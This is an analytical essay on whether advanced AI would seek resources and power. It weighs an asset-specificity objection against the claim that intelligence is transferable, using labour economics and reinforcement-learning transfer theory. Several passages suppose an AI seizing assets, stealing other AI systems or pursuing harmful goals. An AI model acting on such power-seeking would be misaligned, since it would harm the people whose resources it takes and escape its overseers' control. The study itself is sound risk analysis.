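# Intelligence as a transferable resource in arguments about what advanced AI would seek

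## The objection from specific resources and the reply from intelligence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of agent will pursue them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. The page *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents to drivers who are heading for different places but almost all have to stop for fuel sometimes. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about the claim because it would let them predict part of what a very capable system will do without knowing what it ultimately wants.

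The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be there unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves and to acquire resources. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) as basic resources that help with almost any goal. His running example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that even this robot would want more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors.

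The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can infer little about a system's final goals from its intelligence, but instrumental convergence would still let us make some predictions about what it will pursue. His thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats that conclusion as a separate claim that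 needs its own argument.

Bostrom's list has five entries: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He justifies cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition separately. Better judgement makes an agent more likely to get what it wants, though there are exceptions, such as an agent that can rely on expert advice. Resources help because building things takes materials and energy.

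But the argument for resources depends on the available technology, because a resource's value depends on what the agent can do with it. Iron ore, for example, can become nearly anything made of steel, but only if the agent has a steelworks. Bostrom writes that basic resources could serve almost any goal given mature technology, but concedes that without it, agents may often find that acquiring more material isn't worthwhile.

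### What makes an asset specific

A steelworks is a different sort of resource from the ore. It is expensive, it does one kind of job, and it would be worth much less somewhere else. Economists describe this with the notion of asset specificity, the share of an asset's value that is lost when someone moves it to its next-best use:

specificity = (value in present use − value in next-best use) ÷ value in present use

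An asset is specific if its owner cannot move it to other uses or users without losing some of its productive value. Snyder (2024), in *Asset Specificity*, a note for a business economics course, measures specificity by the value lost in moving to the next-best use. By this measure, a machine worth 100 in its present use and 30 in the next-best use is 70% specific. The economist Oliver Williamson built much of his theory of the firm on asset specificity. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009), lists physical, human, site-specific, dedicated, brand-name and temporal forms.

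A coal-burning power station next to a coal mine is a physical example of a specific asset. *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007) contrasts it with a delivery truck, which somebody else could use tomorrow. A brand is a relational example because, as Snyder points out, a brand that reassures customers is necessarily specific to the seller. His example of a knowledge asset is what a phone user has learned about one brand or model, some of which is useless on another. Knowledge can also become specific gradually, as in Williamson's case of workers who learn by doing during a contract.

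The percentage can change while the object stays the same. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printing press whose owner receives $5,500 a day from one publisher and spends $1,500 a day running it, which leaves $4,000. A second publisher would pay $3,500 a day, which would leave $2,000. If moved elsewhere, the press would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The press is 50% specific while the second publisher is available, and 75% specific if that publisher closes down. Specificity also depends on deadlines. Books are less urgent, so a press anywhere in the country can print them, but newspapers have to reach readers fast, which makes newspaper presses more specific than book presses.

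### The objection

If so much of the world's wealth is specific, an AI system with strange goals might gain rather little by seizing it. Nobody seems to have published this objection in full, and the same is true of the reply that intelligence gets round it. Both versions given here are reconstructions from the economics of specific assets and the literature on convergence. The specificity objection runs:

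1. An agent has an instrumental reason to acquire a resource only if the resource would help with its final goal by more than it costs to get and use.
2. Many of the most valuable resources in a modern economy are highly specific: they work in one place, in one relationship or for one use.
3. An agent with unusual final goals would usually want to put these resources to a different use, or would break the relationships they depend on by seizing them.
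4. So most such agents would get only a fraction of the value that the resources have now.
5. A resource is a convergent instrumental goal only if it serves a wide range of final goals.
6. So many valuable resources are not convergent instrumental goals, and an advanced AI would often have little to gain by taking them.

The closest published parallel is a passage in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which stresses that a resource may be irrelevant to an agent's objective, or take more to acquire than it is worth. The paper also shows, in a small formal result, that if an agent gains extra options and keeps all its old ones unchanged, the best expected outcome it can reach cannot get worse, but may not improve. For most final goals, a highly specific asset could be an extra option that makes no difference. The result assumes that gaining the options has no downside, whereas in practice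 acquiring things takes time and can provoke other people.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises a related difficulty. It argues that in many situations, any notion of power general enough to be a convergent goal would not rank the agent's options at all. The choice between owning a newspaper press and owning a trusted brand seems to be one such situation, because which gives more power depends on what the owner wants to do.

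The weak point of the objection is premise 3. An agent can have a very odd final goal and still want to use an asset in the ordinary way. The power station beside the mine is specific to its site, but a system that wanted electricity to compute π or make paperclips would leave the station where it is and keep it running, so the station's specificity would not make it less useful to that system. The premise is more plausible for relational assets, because a brand or a supplier's trust may not survive a seizure.

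The economists' own use of the concept also counts against the conclusion. Klein and colleagues introduced specific assets to explain why firms acquire things. A publisher that depends on one press risks being exploited by the press's owner, so newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't. Few agents have a reason to want a specific asset, but those few can have a strong one. Specificity therefore weakens the case for convergence, which requires many agents to want the same thing, but it is much less reassuring about a particular AI system whose plans depend on a particular asset.

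A highly specific resource can still be worth taking. The machine that is 70% specific keeps 30 of its original 100 in value when put to its next-best use, so an agent that could take it at a cost of 5 would come out 25 ahead. Bostrom makes a similar point about space, where he expects the cost of acquiring resources to fall so far that expansion would be worthwhile even if the gains were marginal. An agent with good enough technology might also have a more valuable next-best use for the machine than anyone has today, if only as a source of metal.

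So the objection doesn't refute convergence on resources in general. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a website of explanations about AI alignment, argues that "acquire resources" is so general a strategy that it is hard to see how avoiding it could be better for most goals. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is much narrower, and some other method is probably better. A useful strategy can still be worse than an alternative. You wouldn't buy a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco if someone else was selling one for $400. The specificity objection has force against the narrower assumption that because agents want resources, they must want the factories, firms and institutions that people value now.

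### The reply

The reply is that intelligence is transferable even if most other assets are not, and that an agent with enough intelligence can make up for the assets it cannot usefully take.

1. Cognitive capability (skill at prediction, planning, learning and choosing means to ends) helps with nearly every final goal.
2. It carries over between domains and settings, so an agent that has it in one place can use it in most others.
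3. It can rebuild specific assets or find replacements for them.
4. So the specificity of other resources puts little limit on what a sufficiently capable agent can achieve.
5. Cognitive capability runs on general resources, chiefly computing hardware and energy.
6. So agents with a wide range of final goals will seek greater cognitive capability and the general resources that it runs on.

Someone who gives the reply from intelligence can accept much of the objection. Most agents may gain little from seizing a brand and still want to be more intelligent. The two arguments conflict at premise 3 of the reply. If an agent can easily use intelligence to replace a specific asset, it hardly matters that the original is hard to transfer.

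Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to stating that premise in print. He complains that people say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", and ask where an AI would get money as if the first humans had found banknotes lying about. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) supports premise 2 with a similar appeal to human history. General intelligence let a species from the African savannah settle in deserts, tundra, tropical forests and on oceanic islands, and the paper calls it a "meta-capability", one that makes other capabilities easier to acquire.

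This is decent evidence that intelligence can eventually produce specific assets, but weaker evidence about what one agent can do in a year or two. Guns and money took many people many generations to develop, with each generation inheriting tools and knowledge from earlier ones. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, illustrates the point with Paul Atreides, the hero of *Dune*, who didn't invent his family's atomic weapons but can unlock them by passing a genetic test. The essay calls this "keyholder" power and gives the familiar case of a billionaire, who is powerful because he can log in to his bank account. Being cleverer than the billionaire doesn't give someone access to his money, though a clever enough person might find a way in without the password.

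The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a real example of the same gap. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, takes this as a reason to expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. His argument is about who collects the returns on intelligence, and he doesn't deny that the returns are large.

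Knowledge assets raise a further doubt about premise 3. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* responds to an argument that critical knowledge is scattered around the world and that no amount of intelligence can simply rediscover tacit expertise, the know-how people have but can't write down. If that is right, a clever newcomer to a chip factory would still need experienced workers or a long period of trial and error. A capable agent can do trial and error well, so the strength of the argument depends on how long the process takes and how much it costs.

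The reply can also easily become true by definition. People often define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide variety of domains. Patel observes that on this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If an agent must succeed in every domain to count as intelligent, then any intelligent agent will succeed in every domain, but this leaves open whether prediction and planning are enough to produce such an agent. The first premise of the reply therefore refers to particular skills and doesn't mention success.

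### Four kinds of transfer

The word "transferable" makes the reply look simpler than it is. Suppose a supermarket chain has an AI system that is very good at planning its deliveries. Someone who asks whether this skill is transferable could mean any of these:

- **Across goals:** would the same skill help someone who wanted the lowest emissions instead of the lowest cost?
- **Across domains:** does being good at planning deliveries help the system to negotiate contracts or design drugs?
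- **Across settings:** would it plan as well for another chain, with other depots, other software and drivers who do things differently?
- **Across owners:** if a competitor bought, copied or stole the system, would the competitor get the same use out of it?

A system can be useful for many goals without being competent in many domains. A delivery planner, for example, might serve any goal that deliveries can serve and still be bad at chemistry. Bostrom notes that an agent could be superintelligent without being good at reasoning about means and ends in every domain.

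Premise 1 of the reply requires only that intelligence transfer across goals. This is the reply's safest step, and it nearly follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence, since a search for good plans can serve any goal. Premise 2 requires transfer across domains and across settings. Neither follows from the definition, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A planner may work well for different supermarket chains but fail at everything except deliveries, or it may understand many subjects but not know which depot floods in winter.

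Premise 3 requires more than skill that transfers across domains and settings. To replace the newspaper's press, an agent would need knowledge of a domain, engineering, and of a setting, including that city's roads and the newspaper's deadlines. It would also need money, time, parts and permission to build. These are complementary assets, which a skill must be combined with to produce anything, and some of them may themselves be specific.

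The argument relies on transfer across owners only at the end, and only for some ways of gaining intelligence. An agent can improve its own algorithms without any such transfer, but one that buys or steals someone else's AI system needs the system's capability to carry over. It might not, because the system may have learned its job from the first owner's records and may still need them.

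## General and specific skills in Becker's theory

Labour economists have long asked a similar question about people: how much of what a worker learns in one job is still useful in the next? The standard framework comes from Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), which treats training as an investment, with a cost now and higher output later. Human capital is the skill and knowledge that such investments build up in a person. Becker divided on-the-job training into general and specific, according to where it raises output.

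General training is useful in many firms besides the one that gives it. Becker's examples are a machinist trained in the army who can use those skills in steel and aircraft firms, and a doctor who interns at one hospital and can then work at others. Perfectly general training raises a worker's productivity by the same amount in many firms. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that gives it than elsewhere, and completely specific training raises it only there. New employees receive some specific training when they learn how their firm is organised.

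Much training is neither completely general nor completely specific, and Becker treats it as the sum of a general part and a specific part. Skills can also be specific to an industry or a country rather than to a single firm. Carpentry, for example, is useful mainly in construction. A French lawyer would have to learn English and American law before earning an American lawyer's income, so staying in France for less money may be rational.

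Becker's distinction mostly concerns what the previous section called transfer across settings. It also concerns transfer across domains when a worker changes occupation as well as employer. It has little bearing on transfer across goals, because two hospitals want much the same thing from a doctor.

The measure of asset specificity also applies to skills, but the result depends on whether we measure the training or the worker's labour as a whole. Suppose a worker produces 120 in a firm whose procedures they know well, and would produce 100 anywhere else. The training that accounts for the extra 20 is 100% specific, but the worker's labour as a whole is only about 17% specific, because it would keep five-sixths of its value if they moved. Becker quotes the economist Alfred Marshall's more extreme example of a head clerk whose departure might cost the business several times his salary, though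 he probably couldn't get half that salary anywhere else.

### Who pays for the training

Becker's next step was to work out who would pay for each kind of training in a competitive labour market. A firm that trains someone has to break even over the whole period of employment, which gives the condition

MP' + G = W + C

MP' is what the trainee could produce during the training period by working full-time instead of training. W is the trainee's wage in that period. C is the full cost of training, including output lost while the trainee is learning. G is the return the firm collects later, when the trained worker produces more than the firm pays in wages.

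With perfectly general training, G is zero. Other firms would get just as much out of the trained worker and will bid the wage up until it equals the worker's output, so the firm that gave the training has to pay the same or lose the worker. The condition then becomes

W = MP' − C

The trainee pays the whole cost of general training by accepting a lower wage while learning. This is reasonable for the trainee, who will collect the whole return, because nobody else can use the skill without the trainee's permission.

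With completely specific training, other firms have no reason to bid more, so the employer can keep some of the return. Let a be the employer's share. In equilibrium the total return equals the cost C, so the employer's return is G = aC. Putting this into the first condition gives

W = MP' − (1 − a)C

The worker pays a share of the cost, 1 − a, and later collects the same share of the return. If a is zero, the equation is the same as the one for general training.

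Suppose a trainee could produce 100 now, and training that costs 20 would raise later output to 120. There is no discounting, so 20 later is worth as much as 20 now. The table also includes training that would raise output by 20 in the present firm and by 10 elsewhere. In the two rows where at least some of the training is specific to the firm, the employer and the worker split the cost and return of the specific part equally.

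| Training | Wage during training | Wage afterwards | Outside offer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly general | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Half general, half specific | 85 | 115 | 110 |
| Completely specific | 90 | 110 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the firm loses 10 in the first period because it pays 90 in wages and 20 for training and gets output worth 100. It earns the 10 back in the second period, when it pays 110 for output worth 120.

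Becker expects the firm and the worker to share the cost and return of training because either can end the job. If the firm paid the whole 20 and kept the whole return, the worker would earn 100 in both periods and could leave for another job at 100 without losing anything, while the firm would lose its investment. If the worker paid and kept the return, the firm could dismiss the worker at no cost to itself, and the worker's wage would drop from 120 to 100. When they share, each loses 10 if the job ends. The split depends on how strongly wages affect quitting and profits affect layoffs, and on other factors such as attitudes to risk.

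The theory therefore predicts that people with specific training will change jobs less often. Becker's best illustration is the American military, which paid much of the cost of training and then paid skilled people less than civilian firms did. Re-enlistment rates were lower in military jobs that taught more skills useful in civilian work. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

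### When the market makes a skill specific

Becker wrote that the effect of training on a worker's output in other firms depends on the market as well as on the training itself, so the same skill can be general in one market and specific in another. In an isolated town with one employer, all training is specific to that firm "no matter what the nature". If firms in an industry agree not to hire each other's staff, skills that are useful throughout the industry become specific to one firm. An enforceable long-term contract has the same effect.

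The machinist in the company town is as good with machines as any other machinist, and if a second factory opened, the skill would become general again without changing. The printing press in the previous section likewise became more specific when a second publisher closed. This complicates the claim that intelligence is transferable. A planner's skill might work equally well in a thousand companies, but if only one of them will give the planner data and act on its plans, the skill is specific to that company for now.

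Less extreme market conditions can have the same effect to a lesser degree. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, started from evidence that firms pay for general training, which under Becker's theory they should never do in a competitive market. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and take an outside exam, so most of what they learn is useful to other employers. A 1991 survey estimated that an apprentice cost an average of about 29,600 marks a year and did work worth about 11,700 marks. American temporary-help agencies teach typing and basic computer skills to people who are not obliged to stay with them afterwards.

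The German figures depend heavily on the accounting assumptions. One can leave out the cost of trainers who would have been on the payroll anyway and assume that skilled workers produce twice what they earn, which also doubles the value of an apprentice's work. On those assumptions, the average apprentice's work was worth more than the training cost the firm. Firms with 500 or more employees still lost about 7,600 marks a year on each apprentice, so the evidence against Becker's prediction is strongest for large firms.

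Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation is that wages often rise more slowly with skill than output does. Suppose finding a new job is costly, so workers can bargain for only three-quarters of what they produce. Training that raises a worker's output from 100 to 120 at any firm then raises the wage from 75 to 90. The employer's margin rises from 25 to 30, so the employer would be willing to contribute up to 5 towards the training. A gap between output and wages isn't enough by itself to give the employer a reason to pay. If the wage rose from 75 to 95, the employer's margin would stay at 25.

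Several things can hold wages back in this way besides the cost of looking for work. Other employers may not know how much training a worker has had, or how able they are. Minimum wages and union agreements can raise the pay of less skilled workers relative to that of skilled ones. Acemoglu and Pischke conclude that such imperfections turn general skills into de facto specific ones. Their companion paper, *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, describes these skills as "technologically" general. The skills would be just as productive in another firm, but the worker can't collect their full value by moving there.

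Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2023) seem to have found a case of this among Indian garment workers. In *Returns to On-the-Job Soft Skills Training*, they estimated that workplace training in soft skills raised productivity by 13.5%, apparently through better teamwork. Such skills should be useful in most factories, yet the training did not affect wages or whether workers stayed. An earlier version, *The Skills to Pay the Bills* (2018), put the employer's net return at 258% eight months after the programme ended.

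General and specific skills can also be worth more together. In Acemoglu and Pischke's example, knowing a piece of software is much more valuable to an employee who knows exactly what their division is trying to do. The software skill is general, but the employee would lose part of its value by leaving. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, show that specific training can encourage firms to pay for general training even when neither skill makes the other more valuable. In their model, specific skill makes the worker more valuable to the present firm than to any other, and the worker and firm bargain over how to split the total value. Extra general skill can then raise the worker's wage by less than it raises output, so the firm gains from providing it.

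### How much workers carry from job to job

Wages are an imperfect guide to how portable a skill is if they don't track productivity closely. Most of the evidence still relies on wages, along with records of which jobs people move to.

Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital?*, concluded that skills are more portable than economists had thought. They looked at tasks such as negotiating, teaching and repairing. Many occupations use the same tasks but in different proportions, so experience should carry over best to a job with a similar mix. They estimated that this task-specific human capital accounts for up to 52% of individual wage growth. The economist Edward Lazear had already proposed a related model in which firms put different weights on the same general skills.

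Gathmann and Schönberg's 2008 draft describes the method in detail, with somewhat different estimates. They took the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers from social security records for 1975 to 2001, and restricted the analysis to men in West Germany. A separate survey recorded which of 19 tasks people did at work. From this they calculated a distance between each pair of 64 occupations, from zero for the same mix of tasks to one for no tasks in common. Bakers and cooks were close together, and bankers and unskilled construction workers were furthest apart. A worker who moved after a year to an occupation at a distance of 0.5 kept half a year's worth of task experience.

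Men who changed occupation moved to similar ones much more often than random choice weighted by occupation size would predict. They also moved to more similar occupations as they gained experience. The draft estimates the wage loss from a forced move using workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed. A highly skilled worker with ten years in an occupation would lose about 12.3% of his wage by moving to a similar occupation and 30.1% by moving to a distant one. These are probably underestimates, since they leave out the loss of a job that suited him particularly well. Someone with no training would have earned part of the new wage, so the 30.1% loss doesn't mean that 70% of his skill survived the distant move.

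The direction of a move matters a lot, but the distance scale treats a move from A to B the same as a move from B to A. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023), in *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement*, measured separately how many new skills a job required and how many old ones it left unused. They followed more than 12,000 German workers who had lost their jobs when their workplaces closed, for up to 15 years, and compared them with similar workers who had not been displaced. Those who found work in their old occupation earned on average 8.7% less per year than before, and those who changed occupation earned 16.5% less.

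Among the people who changed occupation, those whose new job mainly demanded extra skills lost 8.9% and had caught up with the comparison group within seven years. Those whose new job mainly left old skills unused lost 22.4% and were still behind after fifteen years. Most of this difference remained when the economists reweighted the groups to match on measured characteristics before displacement. So the lasting loss seems to come more from having skills that the new job doesn't need than from having to learn new ones.

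Individual losses vary widely around these averages. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied 15,500 workers from West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005. They compared each worker with a weighted combination of similar people whose firms had stayed open. The average loss over five years was 1.26 years' earnings, but the most common loss was 0.28, or about three months' earnings, and nearly a fifth of the workers came out ahead. Education, age, gender, occupation, location and former employer together explained only 17% of the variation. Two people with the same job at the same firm could fare very differently, so a statement such as "this occupation's skills are portable" is at best true on average.

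Lost skill isn't the only reason displaced workers earn less. In the United States, Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found that displaced workers who started new jobs with little or no time out of work had no earnings losses on average. Firm-specific skill should lose its value when a worker leaves, however quickly they find another job, so this suggests that these workers had little of it or were not being paid for it. But people with unusually portable skills may find new jobs fastest.

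Some displaced workers earn less because they lost an employer that paid unusually well. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, at least in Washington State, where *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) attributed only 17% of the losses to it.

Becker's equations suggest an error in the opposite direction. In the worked example, a worker with completely specific training who had to change jobs would lose 10 in wages, from 110 to 100, but the economy would lose 20 in output, because the firm had been collecting the other half of the return. Earnings losses therefore include losses unrelated to skill and leave out the employer's share of the return on the lost skill. They show fairly clearly that skills carry over better to similar work than to different work, but they can't tell us precisely how much of human capital is general.

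### Specialised skills that build on general ones

Many specialised skills are hard to acquire without general ones, but the evidence so far treats the two as separate things that a worker may or may not be able to take to a new job. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025) mapped these dependencies in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, using American survey data on the level of 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge required in nearly a thousand occupations.

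They call a skill general if many occupations need a lot of it, and specific if only a few do. Becker uses the terms differently. Programming is specific on their definition, but a programmer whom many firms would like to hire has general human capital in Becker's sense. Acemoglu and Pischke similarly note that knowing how to run a printing machine is of little use outside the printing industry, but is a general skill as long as many printing firms use similar machines.

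Hosseinioun and colleagues looked for lopsided pairs of skills to find out which skills depend on which. Occupations that require programming usually require mathematics, but many that require mathematics don't require programming, which the researchers took as a sign that programming builds on mathematics. The resulting map has broad skills such as reasoning and oral expression at the top, with specialised skills such as programming and negotiation depending on them. Repairing is one of the exceptions because it doesn't depend mainly on general skills.

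Occupations that require more of the specialised skills that build on general ones, which the researchers call nested skills, pay better. But this premium almost disappears once they control for the level of general skills required. General skills also keep growing after people specialise. In 70 million job moves from 20 million résumés, general and nested skills both rose steadily over the first five moves. The pattern of dependency across occupations became more pronounced between 2005 and 2019.

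This gives some indirect support to the idea that general intelligence is a "meta-capability" that makes other abilities easier to acquire. The map shows which skills jobs require together, not the order in which people have to learn them, and employers may ask for good general skills in senior posts for reasons unrelated to learning. The researchers checked for this by leaving out management jobs and social skills, and their results held up.

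Even if the map is right about learning, a good foundation doesn't give someone the specialised skill. Someone who reasons well and knows mathematics is better prepared to learn programming, but still has to learn it. The nested skills also require the longest education.

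## How far a skill carries over from one goal to another

In many studies of pay, workers gain about as much from years with their present employer as from years of work in general. If Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific skills explains this, people must learn a great deal that is useful only in one firm. But Lazear pointed out in *Firm-Specific Human Capital* (2003) that economists looking for examples tend to come up with things like where the restrooms are and whom to ask to get something done. It is hard to believe that such knowledge is worth as much as everything else a person learns at work.

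Lazear treated every skill as general and assumed that firms use skills in different proportions. In his example, managers at a small Silicon Valley start-up that sells tax-optimisation software to businesses need to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many other firms want each of these skills, but few, if any, want all three in the same mix. A manager who leaves might find a job that uses tax law and economics but little programming, and would probably earn less.

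### The skill-weights model

The simplest version has two skills, A and B. A worker at a given firm earns

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the firm's skill weight on A, or how much A counts towards success there. A worker who moves from a firm with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ loses

loss = (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B)

In Lazear's model, moving to a new firm lowers a worker's pay only if the two firms weight skills differently and the worker is better at one skill than another. Moving can also raise pay, because the new firm may make more use of the worker's stronger skill. Lazear shows that workers who expect to stay will train for their present firm, and so lose more if they have to leave. Those who are almost sure to leave train for the wider market, and on average they gain by moving. Becker's completely specific skill is a special case in which every firm but one gives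 the skill a weight of zero.

In Lazear's simulations, the earnings gap between workers who stayed at a firm and those who left was larger when firms' weights were more spread out. In one version, firms' weights on A were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, half the firms used only A and half used only B, so the average weight was 0.5 in both. When workers had a 90% chance of staying, the first version had stayers earning 0.150 more on average than leavers, and the second had them earning 0.445 more. Leavers earned about 0.5 in both.

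The model also implies that the same skills are less specific in a thick market, where offers are easy to find and firms weight skills similarly. Lazear represents such a market by giving a worker who loses a job two offers instead of one. The worker takes the offer that makes better use of their skills, so the expected loss is smaller. This holds even though workers in thick markets train more narrowly for their present firm.

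In *Skill Remoteness and Post-Layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, Macaluso (2023) measured how much the skills used in a job differ from those used in other jobs in the same American city, giving more weight to jobs that employ more people. Factory workers, for example, have fewer similar jobs to go to in San Diego, where the big employers include hospitals and a university, than in Charlotte, a centre of production and transport. Macaluso found that people who lost a job with an unusual skill mix for their city earned about $10,100 less over the next four years than people who lost a more typical one, a gap of roughly five months' income for the median worker. People in unusual jobs may differ in other ways, so the skill mix may not explain the whole gap. But Poletaev and Robinson, in *Human capital specificity*, also found that wage losses follow changes in the mix of skills more closely than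 changes of industry or occupation.

### Goals in place of firms

Lazear's model is about employers, and this report extends it to final goals. Each final goal has its own λ, and y is how well an agent achieves that goal. A is skill at planning and reasoning, and B is knowledge of one environment, such as a particular city. The goal of proving theorems might have a λ of 0.9, while the goal of making the city's buses run on time might have a λ of 0.3. Suppose an agent has an A of 10 and a B of 2, and could raise B to 8 by learning about the city.

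| Skill weight on planning (λ) | Result with B = 2 | Result with B = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 8.6 |

With B at 2, the same skills achieve 9.2 for the first goal and 4.4 for the bus goal, a loss of 4.8. If λ were between 0.8 and 0.9 for every goal, changing goals could never cause a loss of more than 0.8. The agent's planning skill is 10 in both cases, so whether it counts as general depends on how the weights are spread across goals, which we can't learn by examining the skill alone.

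A small loss from changing goals isn't enough to make a skill valuable, though. If every goal had a λ between 0.1 and 0.2, the loss would again be at most 0.8, but the agent would achieve only 2.8 to 3.6. An agent with 6 of each skill would achieve 6 whatever its goal, so it would lose nothing from a change of goal, but it would still do much worse than the lopsided agent at proving theorems. The reply from intelligence works only if planning's weight is both similar and high for most goals.

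Economists have some evidence about weights, but only for jobs. *Skills and human capital in the labor market* (Deming and Silliman, 2025) proposes treating traditional cognitive skills as making workers more productive in any task, which would give A a positive weight everywhere. It also reports that since 2000 the pay-off to cognitive skills has fallen in the United States, Sweden and Finland, while the pay-off to social skills and traits such as conscientiousness has grown. So even a skill that helps in every task can become less valuable when the economy changes.

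### Reusing what an agent already knows

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, has a theorem with a similar structure. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes a goal by the weight placed on each of several features of what happens. In one example, an agent makes and sells several goods. The production line stays much the same, but whenever prices change, the agent in effect has a new goal.

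Suppose the agent has learned the best way to behave for several old goals. Given a new one, it estimates how well each old way of behaving would do from here, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Barreto and colleagues prove that it will fall short of the best possible result by at most

2 ÷ (1 − γ) × (φ × d + ε)

Here d is the distance between the new goal and the most similar old one, φ is the maximum size of the features, and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is higher for agents that care more about later rewards. The guarantee is weak for these patient agents because the multiplier is 20 when γ is only 0.9.

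In one test, a simulated agent using the method moved through four rooms, picking up three kinds of object whose values changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 tasks, it earned more than twice the average reward of a rival method that also reused old behaviour. In another test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8. But *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that the method treats every goal as a weighted sum of shared features, which limits its use for arbitrary goals.

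The distance d also differs from Lazear's gap between skill weights because it measures how much goals differ in what they value, not in the skills they need. Making paperclips and making staples take nearly the same skills, but d could be large because the two goals value different objects. An agent may therefore find a new goal easy to achieve even when d between it and the agent's old goals is large.

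The worked example treats knowledge of a city as the less general skill, but that knowledge can serve a great many goals within the city. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals in one environment must have learned an accurate model of it, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Their proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. It offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals and works out the probabilities from which one the agent pursues. If the true probability of an outcome is P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

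√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Take an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one. If it can handle 51 sub-goals, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth. If it can handle 501, the estimate is within about 0.03.

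An agent that can plan with such a model could in principle pursue any well-defined goal in that environment without further experience. What it learned by running the buses would help it collect the rubbish, and would also help with harmful goals such as robbing the banks. The original proof assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it and to agents that act partly at random.

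Richens and colleagues also combine their theorem with earlier work to conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent can plan for a new goal if it knows what tends to follow each action. If the environment changes, the agent may also need to know what causes what. This supports the view that skills transfer more easily across goals than across environments.

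### Learning as a general skill

Learning about the city raises the result for the bus goal from 4.4 to 8.6, which closes most of the gap with the 9.2 that the agent could achieve for the theorem goal without any learning. The gain is 4.2, so learning is worthwhile whenever it requires giving up less than that, measured in the same units. For the theorem goal, the same learning would add only 0.6. An agent that had to give up 3 to learn about the city would therefore do so for the bus goal but not for the theorem goal.

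In this model, speed of learning is the most general skill. Planning has no value for a goal with a λ of 0, nor does knowledge of the city for a goal with a λ of 1, but at least one of the two skills has a weight of 0.5 or more for every goal. An agent that can add a unit of either skill by giving up less than 0.5 will therefore gain by learning, whatever its goal. It gains more the longer it pursues the goal, because it gives up value to learn only once and benefits from then on. If the figures are yearly, raising B is worth 21 to the bus agent over five years. An agent with a deadline next week might not benefit for long enough to make learning worthwhile.

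*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how hard the tasks were to generalise to. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes an older phrase for the same idea, "the capacity to acquire capacity".

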